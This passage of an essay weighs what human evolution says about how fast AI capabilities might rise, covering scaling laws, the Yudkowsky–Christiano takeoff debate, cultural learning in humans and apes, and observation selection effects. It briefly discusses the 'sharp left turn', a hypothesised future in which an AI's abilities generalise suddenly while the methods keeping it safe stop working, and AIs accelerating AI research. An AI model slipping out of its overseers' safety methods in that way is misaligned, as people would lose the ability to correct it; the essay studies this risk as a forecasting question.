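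His point about data comes from AI research. In 2022, researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, and then tested the result by training a larger model, Chinchilla. They found that a model's prediction error roughly followed

*E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. A larger model reduces only the middle term. With a fixed amount of text, extra size helps less and less, and the error never falls below *E* + *B*/*D*^0.28. If brains obey a similar rule, an animal that has to learn almost everything in one lifetime would at some point gain very little from more neurons, and would still have to feed them.

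Another participant in the discussion doubted that anyone could convert neurons and experience into parameters and text, even to within a factor of ten. A rough calculation seems to support this doubt. DeepMind's results imply that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens, or short pieces of text, per parameter. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse counts as a parameter, a person would need about 2,000 trillion pieces of data. A thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, and so would have needed about two million pieces per second.

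Whether the human brain is too large or too small for its data depends entirely on what counts as a piece of data, and nobody knows how to decide that for a brain. If the brain gets one piece per second, it is two million times too large. But the optic nerve carries roughly ten million bits per second, and if each bit counts as a piece, the brain is five times too small.

If Cannell is right, the ceiling applies to brains that learn for a single lifetime. Developers can train an AI system on more text than any person could read, and can copy what it has learned into other systems. Cannell also does not expect technology to stop where evolution did. He notes that engineers can use rare elements and high-energy manufacturing processes, while living things have to build themselves from common materials.

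### Tallinn's question

In September 2021 Tallinn commented on a series of conversations about AI risk between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo. He summarised Yudkowsky's view using the image of a pit. An AI system that gets close enough to the edge will fall in and keep improving until it is far beyond humans. The main evidence was again the human line, in which evolution slightly modified a brain that was good at recognising bananas, and rovers on Mars soon followed.

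Tallinn largely accepted this, but he wondered why humans had "remained stuck at the edge". He could imagine a much steeper pit, in which evolution would have produced superintelligence by itself. Instead, evolution made little progress for 100,000 years or so while people slowly learned enough to start building artificial minds. He thought that the human genome stopping so close to the edge limits how steep the pit can be.

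Yudkowsky offered three possible answers. Larger brains may have stopped helping, or greater intelligence may have stopped producing more offspring, before humans got far enough to make further progress easy. People who invent things like science may also have trouble keeping most of the value they create, so they get little reward for taking humanity further. The third possibility is that humans did fall in, by inventing AI.

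The first answer leaves more room for a ceiling than the others do. If larger brains stopped helping, there was a ceiling on brains a little above the human level. If they would have helped but no longer led to more children, the limit was on evolution. The limit was also on evolution if inventors gain too little from their inventions, because a trait that benefits everyone equally does not spread. The answer about AI fits the facts, but it means the steep part of the rise came from civilisation rather than brains. Humans would have made that rise over some 300,000 years with brains of about the same size, so it would tell us little about what a better brain can do. Yudkowsky did allow that the halt might be a mild warning sign.

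Tallinn replied that a superintelligence that wanted only to copy itself would be a perfect success by evolution's standard, yet evolution had not got past human level for at least ten thousand generations. But natural selection can't favour a trait for a benefit that comes only much later. Each small step towards superintelligence would have had to lead to more surviving children at the time.

A commenter objected that ten thousand generations is very short in evolutionary time, and that reaching the present so quickly is a sign that evolution fell into the pit. At 25 years each, ten thousand generations is 250,000 years, or about 4 percent of the time since the split from chimpanzees. *The origin of the human language faculty* cites a 1995 calculation by Worden that evolution has a speed limit, which varies surprisingly little across different mixtures of mutation, selection and chance.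 If such a limit applies per generation, evolution could have done only about 4 percent as much redesigning in that time as in the whole period since the split.

The objection is therefore good if the next improvement needed new wiring, but much weaker if it only needed a larger brain. The standard deviation of human brain size is about a tenth of the average. If selection had raised the average by only a thousandth of a standard deviation per generation, brains would have doubled in size after ten thousand generations. Evolution had plenty of time to enlarge the human brain further, so either the benefits of a larger brain no longer outweighed the drawbacks or something else prevented the growth.

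Another commenter thought that cultural change had overtaken genetic change. A tribe could benefit from a better tool or custom within a few generations, so the ability to learn from other people became the most important thing about a brain. This resembles Miles's theory but is more plausible, because selection continues but favors a different trait.

Tallinn's inference supports at most a limit on how quickly intelligence improves with small genetic changes near the human level, not a ceiling. It would apply to AI only if AI improved along a similar curve. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues for a comparable limit on different grounds, that good ideas get harder to find once the easier ones have been found. From 1971 to 2014, for example, the productivity of research into computer chips fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far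 more.

Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems, not from whoever works on them. He adds that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation became infinitely fast but the last tenth stayed the same, the whole would be only ten times faster. Unlike the evolutionary arguments, this reasoning would apply to any mind. But it gives no reason to think the slowdown will begin near the human level. Thorstad accepts that research may go somewhat beyond present knowledge before the slowdown becomes serious, and AI systems have already passed the best people at some tasks.

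### What a ceiling should look like

If there is a ceiling that many lineages are under pressure to reach and none can pass, several of them should end up just below it. This is an inference from the meaning of "ceiling", and none of these writers applies it to the gap between human and animal intelligence. Eyes are a good example of the pattern. Several species have reached the limit of sensitivity, since the light-sensitive rod cells of toads, monkeys and humans can all respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light.

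In intelligence, by contrast, no living species is just below humans. We would expect this gap if one lineage had recently moved ahead and the others had never come near any limit. Even if the ceiling made further gains much harder rather than impossible, some other species should have got closer to it than chimpanzees have.

Someone who believes in a ceiling could reply that only the human line was under strong pressure to become more intelligent, so no other species approached the limit. That may be true, but it weakens the original argument, which depends on evolution having had ample time and pressure to produce a species above humans. If many lineages were under that pressure, the believer still has to explain why there aren't many species just below human level. Otherwise, the evidence for a ceiling is a single lineage that stopped, and it could have stopped for many reasons.

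The gap between humans and living animals could be misleading, because humans may have outlasted other species that were once close to them in intelligence. Neanderthals evolved separately for several hundred thousand years and ended up with brains as large as ours, which is roughly what a ceiling on brain size predicts. But this is weak evidence for a ceiling, because both species inherited fairly large brains from the same ancestor.

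Several species may cluster at a lower level of intelligence. Apes, crows and elephants all have some claim to be unusually clever, and they are only distantly related. If they turned out to be about equally intelligent, that would suggest a barrier well below human level, which humans somehow passed. Miles's lower ceiling, where cheating keeps clever animals in small groups, is a barrier of this kind.

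*The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, a forum essay, reasons similarly about why civilisations that spread between the stars seem so rare. If intelligent animals evolved separately from a very simple common ancestor, the steps up to about the level of a dolphin can't be extremely improbable. The improbable step must be somewhere else, and the essay lists the step from dolphin to human intelligence as a candidate. A barrier there would help explain the gap between humans and other animals, but it would not be evidence of another barrier just above us. Humans, the only species known to have passed it, have since advanced a great deal.

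Bostrom offers a reason to expect humans to be far from any upper limit on intelligence. In *Science AMA series*, an online question session from 2014, he called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were especially well suited to it. If intelligence rises gradually in a lineage, civilisation can begin once it is just enough for farming, writing and science. Civilisation then develops much faster than brains evolve, so the species that builds it will still be close to that minimum when it starts to wonder about its own intelligence.

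The dates fit this only moderately well. People had brains of about the present size for nearly 300,000 years before they built the first cities, so brain size can't have been the only requirement. Perhaps they also needed a stable climate, larger populations or more accumulated knowledge. But 300,000 years is only about 5 percent of the time since the split from chimpanzees, and a species that took that long to build cities could still be fairly close to the minimum.

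If humans are near the least intelligence that can start a civilisation, as Bostrom argues, and also near the most that any mind can have, those two levels must be close together. Bostrom does not discuss this coincidence, and there is no obvious reason for it. The first level depends on what it takes to farm, write and organise large groups, and the second depends on how hard all further problems are. It is simpler to suppose that the limit on any mind is well above us, although Bostrom's argument does not show how far. His argument also does not explain why human brains stopped growing so long before civilisation began.

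## The case that evolution was selecting for something else

The arguments for a steep rise and for a ceiling both work only if evolution favoured intelligence for a long time. Christiano thinks natural selection hardly favoured the abilities that make humans powerful until late in human evolution. If he is right, those abilities could have appeared suddenly even if they were not hard to improve gradually, and we can learn little about AI from their sudden appearance.

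### Christiano's argument

Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolution hardly selected chimpanzees for skill at designing technology, doing science or building on other chimpanzees' discoveries. Richard Ngo quotes the argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and names it the changing selection pressures argument. A chimpanzee leaves more offspring if it finds food, avoids leopards and handles its rivals well. These abilities overlap a little with the technological and scientific ones, and Christiano thinks evolution produced humans only because of the overlap. But a process that has never selected for an ability has probably missed easy ways to improve it, so a few simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at technology or at accumulating culture.

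Such changes could not have spread because of benefits that came only later. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, but many benefits of human intelligence go to groups.

But selection can quickly start to favour different traits when a species or its surroundings change. Ngo mentions runaway sexual selection as a possible parallel. Once peahens prefer long tails, peacocks' tails can grow much longer in a fairly short time, although long feathers were no harder to grow before. This would look like a breakthrough to someone measuring tails, even if the number of offspring had hardly changed. Similarly, Christiano thinks human history looks abrupt because we measure it by technology, which evolution had mostly not been selecting for.

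AI developers want useful systems from the start. If an easy change would make a system much more useful, they should find it while systems are still weak, so usefulness should rise fairly steadily. Christiano grants that sudden shifts often happen within a training run, but he doesn't expect one across the whole field. Steady progress could still be very fast. He expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes more than twenty years.

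Christiano also points out that his story limits how much we should infer from the human jump, even if we aren't sure it is true. Suppose that, before looking at human history, we would have given probability *s* to selection shifting late and suddenly towards technology and culture. Then even if intelligence improves smoothly, the probability of a jump like the human one was at least about *s*. Seeing the jump can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence rises steeply by at most 1/*s*. If *s* is 1/3, someone who gave a steep rise a probability of 1/5 should raise it to at most 3/7.

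Much of the disagreement is about how large *s* is. In a 2021 response to the essay, Yudkowsky said that a theory often deserves a low prior probability if it explains away the few contrary facts we have. He also thought Christiano was assuming smooth progress instead of arguing for it.

Yudkowsky explained Christiano's view to Jaan Tallinn with an analogy to flight. Evolution was not selecting for fast flight, but it happened to produce an organism so sophisticated that a few alterations turned it into a jet engine. Manufacturers profit from speed, so they would build crude propeller planes long before they could build a jet. Evolution produced no propeller planes, perhaps because they brought no reproductive benefit or because no series of small steps led to them.

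Yudkowsky accepts a weak version of this. He compared GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to a paper aeroplane, and agreed that biology could not have produced it. But he doubts that more capable systems, the propeller planes in his analogy, would double the world economy before somebody scaled them up to jets. Tallinn was less impressed by Christiano's argument, and said that driving fast towards a cliff won't cushion the fall.

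Tallinn's remark assumes the cliff exists, but Christiano argues that the human record is poor evidence for one. Yudkowsky's better objection is that selection, whatever it was favouring, turned an ape into a human with fairly few genetic changes, so there must be at least one design in which small changes make a mind far more general. AI developers could come across something similar.

Christiano can accept that and still expect developers to find generality early. Evolution added the last ingredients to a brain that was already very sophisticated, whereas developers looking for generality would probably first get a feeble version of it in systems much simpler than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky called this very plausible but disagreed about what comes next. He thought a company might then give the feeble system a hundred times as much computing power and get dramatic results in far less than five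 years.

### Ngo's critique

Ngo divides the relevant abilities into general cognitive skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are fairly good at the general and social skills but badly lack the cultural ones. Parrots can pronounce words, yet no parrot species has anything like a simple language. Ngo offers three possible explanations, with very rough probabilities that each is the most important:

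- Cultural skills are not very useful to a species with less general and social ability than humans have (40 percent).
- Cultural skills would be useful to such a species, but selection doesn't directly favour them (45 percent).
- Cultural skills are too complex for such a species to evolve (15 percent).

Only the explanation to which Ngo gives 45 percent fits Christiano's argument well, so Ngo puts more than half of his probability on explanations that weaken it. If culture is useful only to an animal that is already clever, its value could rise abruptly as other abilities improve, even under constant selection. If culture is too complex to evolve without those abilities, it could also arrive abruptly once they are in place. In either case, AI developers who had aimed at usefulness all along might still see a jump.

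Ngo also sees problems with the explanation that fits. Language needs a listener who trusts the speaker, so an individual may gain little by being the first to talk. But helping others faces similar obstacles, and many animals do it, probably because the behaviour began among relatives. The biologist Kevin Laland thinks language may have begun among relatives too. If chimpanzees can evolve to help one another, it is odd that they never evolved some simple culture that would have been even more useful. Ngo still gives this explanation the highest probability, because he can imagine a few thousand years of selective breeding giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

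A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argued that there must have been simple changes that made apes better at accumulating culture, because otherwise humans could hardly have evolved. The commenter thought the debate should instead be about whether AI developers would overlook changes like these.

Ngo thinks people might neglect some simple but powerful improvements to AI. He gave only a 30 percent probability to the claim that they will continually pursue all of them. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, most of the field dismissed neural networks, which now dominate it. Ngo also suspects that if we had never seen a cultural species, we would not have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees.

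Christiano could answer that oversights are common in technology but that finding one rarely causes a sudden jump in performance. Ngo doubts that AI will follow this pattern, because a training process designs most of the system and developers don't understand in detail how it works. Developers may also be unable to specify the abilities they want. If they train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over, they are aiming at usefulness only indirectly, and might miss things for much the same reason evolution did.

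An overlooked idea could matter more as computing power grows. If an idea doubles what a system can do with its computing power, developers who find it when they have one unit of computing gain the equivalent of one more unit, while those who find it when they have a hundred units gain the equivalent of a hundred more. If ideas and computing power are instead substitutes, the differences between ideas matter less as computing power grows. Ngo guesses that they were substitutes when researchers built a lot of specialist knowledge into their programs, and that their effects now increasingly multiply.

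He also gives a reason to expect smooth progress. An animal that lacks one vital ability dies, but people can do the parts of a job that an AI can't. An AI system could therefore become steadily more valuable while it still lacked something important, and adding the missing ability might cause only a modest change. This seems to me a stronger defence of Christiano than the claim that developers won't overlook anything, but it applies only while people are doing a large part of the work.

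### Foragers and lost explorers

Christiano's argument is more convincing if human power comes mainly from culture, because selection could more plausibly have neglected an animal's ability to learn from others than its ability to solve problems. Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, makes the best-known case for culture in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. He discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*.

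Henrich's favourite evidence comes from European explorers who got lost. They had normal human brains and some of the best equipment of their time, but they often starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. The camels that one expedition lost in Australia did fine, because camels can smell water from far away and detoxify many plant poisons. Central Australia now has many feral camels. Humans have lost many biological adaptations like these and depend on learned techniques instead.

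Some of those techniques would be very hard for one person to invent. Bitter cassava, a root crop, contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste, so a sensible person might stop there and be poisoned over years. People in South America developed a long series of steps that makes it safe. When traders brought the plant to Africa without the full recipe, people processed it badly and became ill. Henrich thinks nobody had to understand the chemistry, because households that processed their cassava more carefully were healthier and had more children, and their neighbours copied them.

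Makers of good tools may not fully understand them either. When researchers asked Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania how their bows work, the bow makers knew some of the mechanics but not the importance of compression in the wood. They had also never tried other materials. Hunting skill also depends heavily on knowledge. In several societies, men run fastest in their early twenties, but the best hunters are between about 36 and 40. At 18, a hunter doesn't yet bring home enough to feed himself.

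These examples are good evidence that human brains achieve little without inherited knowledge. They are weaker evidence about how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is cultural, because they compare humans with other humans. A lost explorer raised among the Hadza could have learned to make the bow, but a chimpanzee raised there could not. If human power is roughly the product of how well people learn and how much there is to learn, removing either one leaves very little, so we can't credit the whole result to whichever one we removed.

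Henrich's account of how culture began does support Christiano, though it also fits Ngo's suggestion that culture is of little use at first. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so if nobody nearby knows anything useful, an animal does better to use its brain for solving problems alone, and shared knowledge never starts to accumulate. Henrich thinks several conditions helped human ancestors overcome this obstacle two or three million years ago. They had hands that could use tools, and predators on the savanna may have forced them to live in groups of perhaps a few hundred, where somebody was more likely to know something worth copying.

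The climate had also begun to fluctuate more. In models of cultural evolution, learning from others does best when the environment changes at a moderate rate. When change is slow, genes have time to adapt, so instincts do better. When it is very fast, what parents know is out of date, so individuals do better learning for themselves. If this is how it happened, selection for cultural learning became strong late, as Christiano's argument requires, and it did so because the more culture there was, the more there was to gain from learning it. AI systems that learned from one another might go through something similar.

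### Toddlers and apes

A more direct way to compare brains is to test people before they have absorbed much culture. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, a very large sample for this kind of research. The physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing a tool that would work, covered space, quantity and cause. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, using a pointing gesture to find something and copying a solution.

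*Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) reports that the children got about 74 percent right on the social tasks and the apes about 33 percent. In one of these tasks, an experimenter showed how to get food or a toy out of a tube. The children copied the method, but the apes tended to bite the tube or try to break it. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees did about equally well. *Baby versus Chimp* (2007) notes that the chimpanzees were slightly ahead on cause and effect and about level on space. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on the physical tasks too.

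Herrmann and colleagues took this as support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis. On this view, humans have a special set of social skills that appear early in childhood and let them take part in a culture, and most of their other advantages come from what they then learn. The lead in social skills seems real. In a follow-up, Wobber (2014) found that children were already ahead of chimpanzees and bonobos on social tasks at age two, and further ahead by four.

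The tie on the physical tasks is harder to interpret. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the chimpanzees in the 2007 tests were ten years old on average, so animals most of the way to adulthood were matching children aged two and a half. Human children later get much better at physical reasoning, partly through teaching and partly because their brains are still developing, and the test can't separate the two effects.

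The battery may also be too crude to detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as the great apes. Ravens, whose brains are far smaller, have also done about as well. If these tasks don't separate macaques from chimpanzees, which have several times as many neurons, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is not strong evidence that the two reason equally well. The social comparison has a different weakness, which is that the children were copying their own species and the apes were copying a human.

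Social and individual learning may not be separate abilities. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are fairly sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. All the animals lived in zoos, so their surroundings were similar. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems alone, and they explored new things more cautiously and less roughly. This fits a version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis in which selection for learning from others also improves individual learning. If that version is right, culture might have led to better human brains rather than substituting for them.

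### Copying skills and losing them

Better copying can make a surprisingly large difference to how long a skill survives. Suppose that one person knows a skill and teaches one learner, who later teaches another, and that each learner copies it correctly with probability *p*. The expected number of people who hold the skill before someone gets it wrong, counting the first, is

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

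At 90 percent accuracy the chain lasts for ten people on average, at 95 percent for twenty, and at 99 percent for a hundred. If each person represents a generation of 25 years, improving from 90 to 95 percent means the skill lasts 500 years instead of 250, which gives people twice as long to add to it. Improving from 50 to 55 percent only lengthens the chain from 2 people to about 2.2.

Ngo cites the doubling, which comes from experiments by Hannah Lewis and Laland, to support his suggestion that culture suddenly becomes valuable to a species that is already good at other things. If memory or attention improved steadily, copying accuracy could improve steadily too, and culture would still seem to take off near the end. But the formula depends on a single line of teachers and pupils. In a real group, someone who learns a skill badly can learn it again from somebody else, which is one reason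 to expect larger groups to keep more of their skills.

Tasmania is the best-known example of a small group losing skills. Rising seas cut the island off from the rest of Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, with one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. They had no bone tools, hardly any fitted clothing and no fishing gear, although archaeologists have found bone points and fish remains in older layers. In a 2004 paper, Henrich argued that the population had been too small to maintain more complicated skills.

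In his model, everyone in a population of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, but copies vary, with a spread of *β*, and occasionally one turns out better than the original. The average level of skill then changes each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

In a large population there are more lucky copies, so skills improve. Below some critical size they get worse, and the hardest skills decline most because their *α* is large. The critical size is very sensitive to the ratio of *α* to *β*. At a ratio of 8, a population needs about 1,700 people to keep a skill, far fewer than Tasmania had, but at a ratio of 9 it needs about 4,500, slightly more than Tasmania had. Nobody has measured the ratio for bone tools or fishing.

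The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on environment than on population size. People who face a high risk of going hungry make elaborate equipment, and Tasmanians may not have needed it. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that neither archaeology nor records of living foragers support a general link between population size and cultural complexity. Henrich and others have defended the models.

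Fishing and bone tools seem to have disappeared from Tasmania only about 4,000 years ago, many thousands of years after the island was cut off. This could be the kind of slow decline Henrich describes, or people could have changed their diet because other food was more rewarding. Some of the mainland technology that Tasmanians lacked may also have been invented after the separation, in which case they never lost it.

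Henrich's book has a clearer case from northwest Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many older members of an isolated Inuit group, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows. The group learned to make both again when other Inuit reached them some forty years later, so they evidently hadn't given them up by choice. The group numbered only a few hundred, though, so the case shows that a very small population can lose skills after a disaster, and doesn't establish what happened to several thousand Tasmanians.

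### Pope's bottleneck

In his April 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope used culture to argue that the jump in human abilities is no evidence about AI. The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for a future in which an AI's abilities suddenly become far more general while the methods that had kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew enormously in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

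Pope says this happened because almost everything that animals learned had been lost when they died. An animal's brain makes an enormous number of small adjustments during its life, but only its genes pass to the next generation. If a brain made two adjustments a second, it would make about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection would adjust the genes once. Even if people passed on only one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

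The calculation treats one adjustment in a brain as equivalent to one generation of natural selection, an assumption nobody can check. But even if Pope's figure is a thousand times too high, culture would still be a hundred times faster than evolution. On his account, the brains of human ancestors could have improved smoothly until those ancestors were just able to pass on useful amounts of knowledge, and progress would then have sped up dramatically.

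AI developers don't have the same waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into training a single large model and keep what it learns. Each new model usually starts from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last. If it uses ten times as much, reusing all the computing power that went into the old model would add only about a tenth. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, which is no reason for other companies to expect their own cars to explode.

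Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argued that if humans had taken millions of years of gradual progress to build a civilisation, everyone would see this as a reason to expect slow, steady progress from AI, so the jump that actually happened must be some evidence against expecting it. Pope replied that it would be close to impossible for a civilisation to develop that slowly. He thinks a species that began to pass on its learning would have jumped whether or not minds have a general tendency to jump, so the human case doesn't help us decide whether they do.

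Christiano's bound applies here too, with *s* close to 1. Mowshowitz is right that evidence still counts when someone has a good explanation for it. If we were 90 percent sure that the bottleneck alone would have produced the jump, the human case could raise the odds of a general tendency by at most about a ninth. At 50 percent, it could double them. Evolution is therefore weak evidence or almost none, depending on how well the biology supports Pope's explanation.

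Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks it holds up badly. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, he lists many ways animals pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young and are imitated by them, mothers' hormones affect their unborn young, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10 percent of neurons respond the same way whether the monkey makes a hand movement or watches another animal make it. A brain with so many of these neurons seems able to copy a great deal. If copying more had been so valuable, Kulveit would expect evolution to have used this ability long before humans.

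He suspects that something else changed and made further copying worthwhile, perhaps fire, symbolic language, trade, or the first ideas that spread easily from one brain to another. Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits is a magic spell that helps the speaker survive. Animals there could have had plenty of capacity to copy the string for millions of years, and the jump would come when one of them stumbled on it. If human culture began like that, AI might also make equally sudden discoveries.

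A commenter replied that none of the animal channels can carry general knowledge about the world, and without language they hardly matter. That seems right about hormones and beaver dams, and at least partly right about imitation. A young chimpanzee can copy how its mother cracks a nut, but she can't tell it about a drought that happened before she was born. But this reply makes language the important change, and Kulveit thinks a symbolic language is the kind of invention that could appear suddenly.

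Kulveit also warns against working backwards from modern humans. Nobody thinks chihuahuas became pets because their wild ancestors were unusually small and harmless. Similarly, selection has been adapting human brains to culture for some ten thousand generations, so today's toddlers may be so good at copying because their ancestors already had culture, not because better copying started culture. This is a serious problem for using the tests of apes and children to explain how the gap began.

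Pope does think AI could improve very quickly if AI systems took over AI research or gathered their own training data much faster than people can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times faster than the one before it. Mowshowitz thinks both are very similar to what humans did. He compares AIs that improve AI to people who work out how to teach other people, and AIs that look for training data to people who create lessons for their children. He adds that if many copies of an AI could do a researcher's work at high speed, research might well accelerate by orders of magnitude.

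Some of the waste that Pope describes also remains in AI. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, and then asking about it in a new chat. The new chat would have no record of the explanation. Developers have since given chat systems ways to save notes between conversations, but a model's training usually doesn't include most of what its many copies work out each day. If developers found a good way to combine all of that, the gain might be large, but it would still be much smaller than Pope's factor of 100,000, because these models already start with most of what people have written down.

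### If the gap is mainly cultural

If culture explains most of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved, the gap mostly reflects how far a species can pull away from its relatives once its knowledge accumulates. We can't use it to work out how much ability the tripling of the brain added to each individual, or to predict what the next tripling would add. It also doesn't point to a ceiling on minds in general, because brains may have stopped growing, as Cannell suggests, when a larger one no longer improved learning enough to make up for the extra food it needed.

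A cultural threshold would also explain why no species seems to be just below humans. Suppose that everyone who knows a skill tries to teach it to two others. In a species where each attempt succeeds 45 percent of the time, each individual with the skill passes it on to an average of 0.9 others, and the skill dies out after reaching about ten individuals on average. In a species where 55 percent of attempts succeed, each passes it on to an average of 1.1 others, and a new skill has about one chance in three of lasting indefinitely. Testing individuals would hardly distinguish the two species, but the second would accumulate skills for as long as it existed, while the first would keep losing them and look like any other clever animal.

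Something similar could happen with AI, even if each system were only slightly better than the last. AI systems began with human knowledge, but they might have a threshold of their own, like the one in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison. They would cross it when each discovery by one system led, on average, to more than one further discovery by others.

There is no particular reason for AI systems to need exactly human-level intelligence before they can build on each other's discoveries. Humans managed it with slow speech, faulty memories and pupils who had to start from nothing. AI systems that can make exact copies of what they know might manage it while each is still worse than a person at many things. But they might need to be well above human level if the remaining discoveries are much harder than learning to use fire or make cassava safe to eat, or if they can't tell their good ideas from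 their bad ones.

Patel asked Henrich whether billions of AIs that could share everything they knew would form a collective brain far beyond any human society. Henrich thought this had great potential but said he had no strong opinion. He worried that such a system might be too uniform. Many human inventions began when someone made a mistake while copying or happened to meet a person who knew something different, so AIs that copied one another perfectly would need another source of variation.

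## The case that one example proves little

Yudkowsky, Miles, Christiano and the others all try to explain why humans are so far ahead of other animals. A sceptic might doubt that we know enough to choose between their explanations, let alone use one in a forecast about AI. Human-level intelligence has evolved once that we know of, and only a species that has it can ask how it evolved.

The way our one example was selected is a bigger problem than having only one. Suppose an urn holds either 90 percent red balls or 10 percent, and we think the two are equally likely. Drawing one red ball at random raises the probability of the mostly red urn from 50 to 90 percent, so even a single example can tell us a lot. But if a friend looks into the urn and always hands us a red ball, we learn only that it contains at least one. Human evolution is like the friend's ball, because every intelligent species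 will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rare such species are. This bias, called an observation selection effect, arises because only a world containing observers can be observed.

### The evolutionary argument for AI

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, work out what this bias does to a popular argument that engineers can build human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers put a similar argument into premises. In the version that Shulman and Bostrom examine most closely, it goes roughly like this:

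1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Another version replaces premise 3 with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun the relevant part of evolution. Both versions depend on premise 2.

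Premise 3 depends on engineers being good at finding things that evolution finds slowly. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for an industrial civilisation. Shulman treats the difficulty for evolution as an upper bound on the difficulty for us. That seems reasonable, but the bound is useful only if we know how hard the problem was for evolution.

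The selection effect undermines premise 2. Suppose there is a smooth path from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life eventually produce a species like us. Or suppose that producing such a species takes so much luck that it happens on only one planet in 10^1000. In both cases, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that intelligence evolved. Shulman contrasts this with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect bats and dolphins not to have it, and we would still be here to notice its absence. We can therefore infer from the existence of sonar that it isn't extremely hard to evolve, but we can't make the same inference about intelligence.

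### Two rules for observers

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias, and the two leading rules give very different answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from their reference class, the group of observers they count themselves among. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

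Shulman and Bostrom illustrate both with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know these rules but not how the coin landed, and you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10.

Under SSA, heads and tails were equally likely before you saw your room number. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1 percent of people are. Your room number therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under SIA, your existence had already made tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Your room number cancels this out, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

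Shulman gives a simpler example of the reasoning behind SIA. A radio show tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the telephone directory if it lands heads and a hundred if tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails is much more likely. SIA treats existing as similar to getting the call. Critics can reply that people who don't get a call are still there to notice that, while people who never exist can't notice anything.

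SSA mostly supports the sceptic's view of evolution. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard, so our own existence doesn't help us decide which. Finding sonar on Earth is still evidence about how easily sonar evolves. If we began by thinking it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1 percent or 100 percent of the planets that have observers, finding it on Earth makes the higher figure a hundred times as likely as the lower one.

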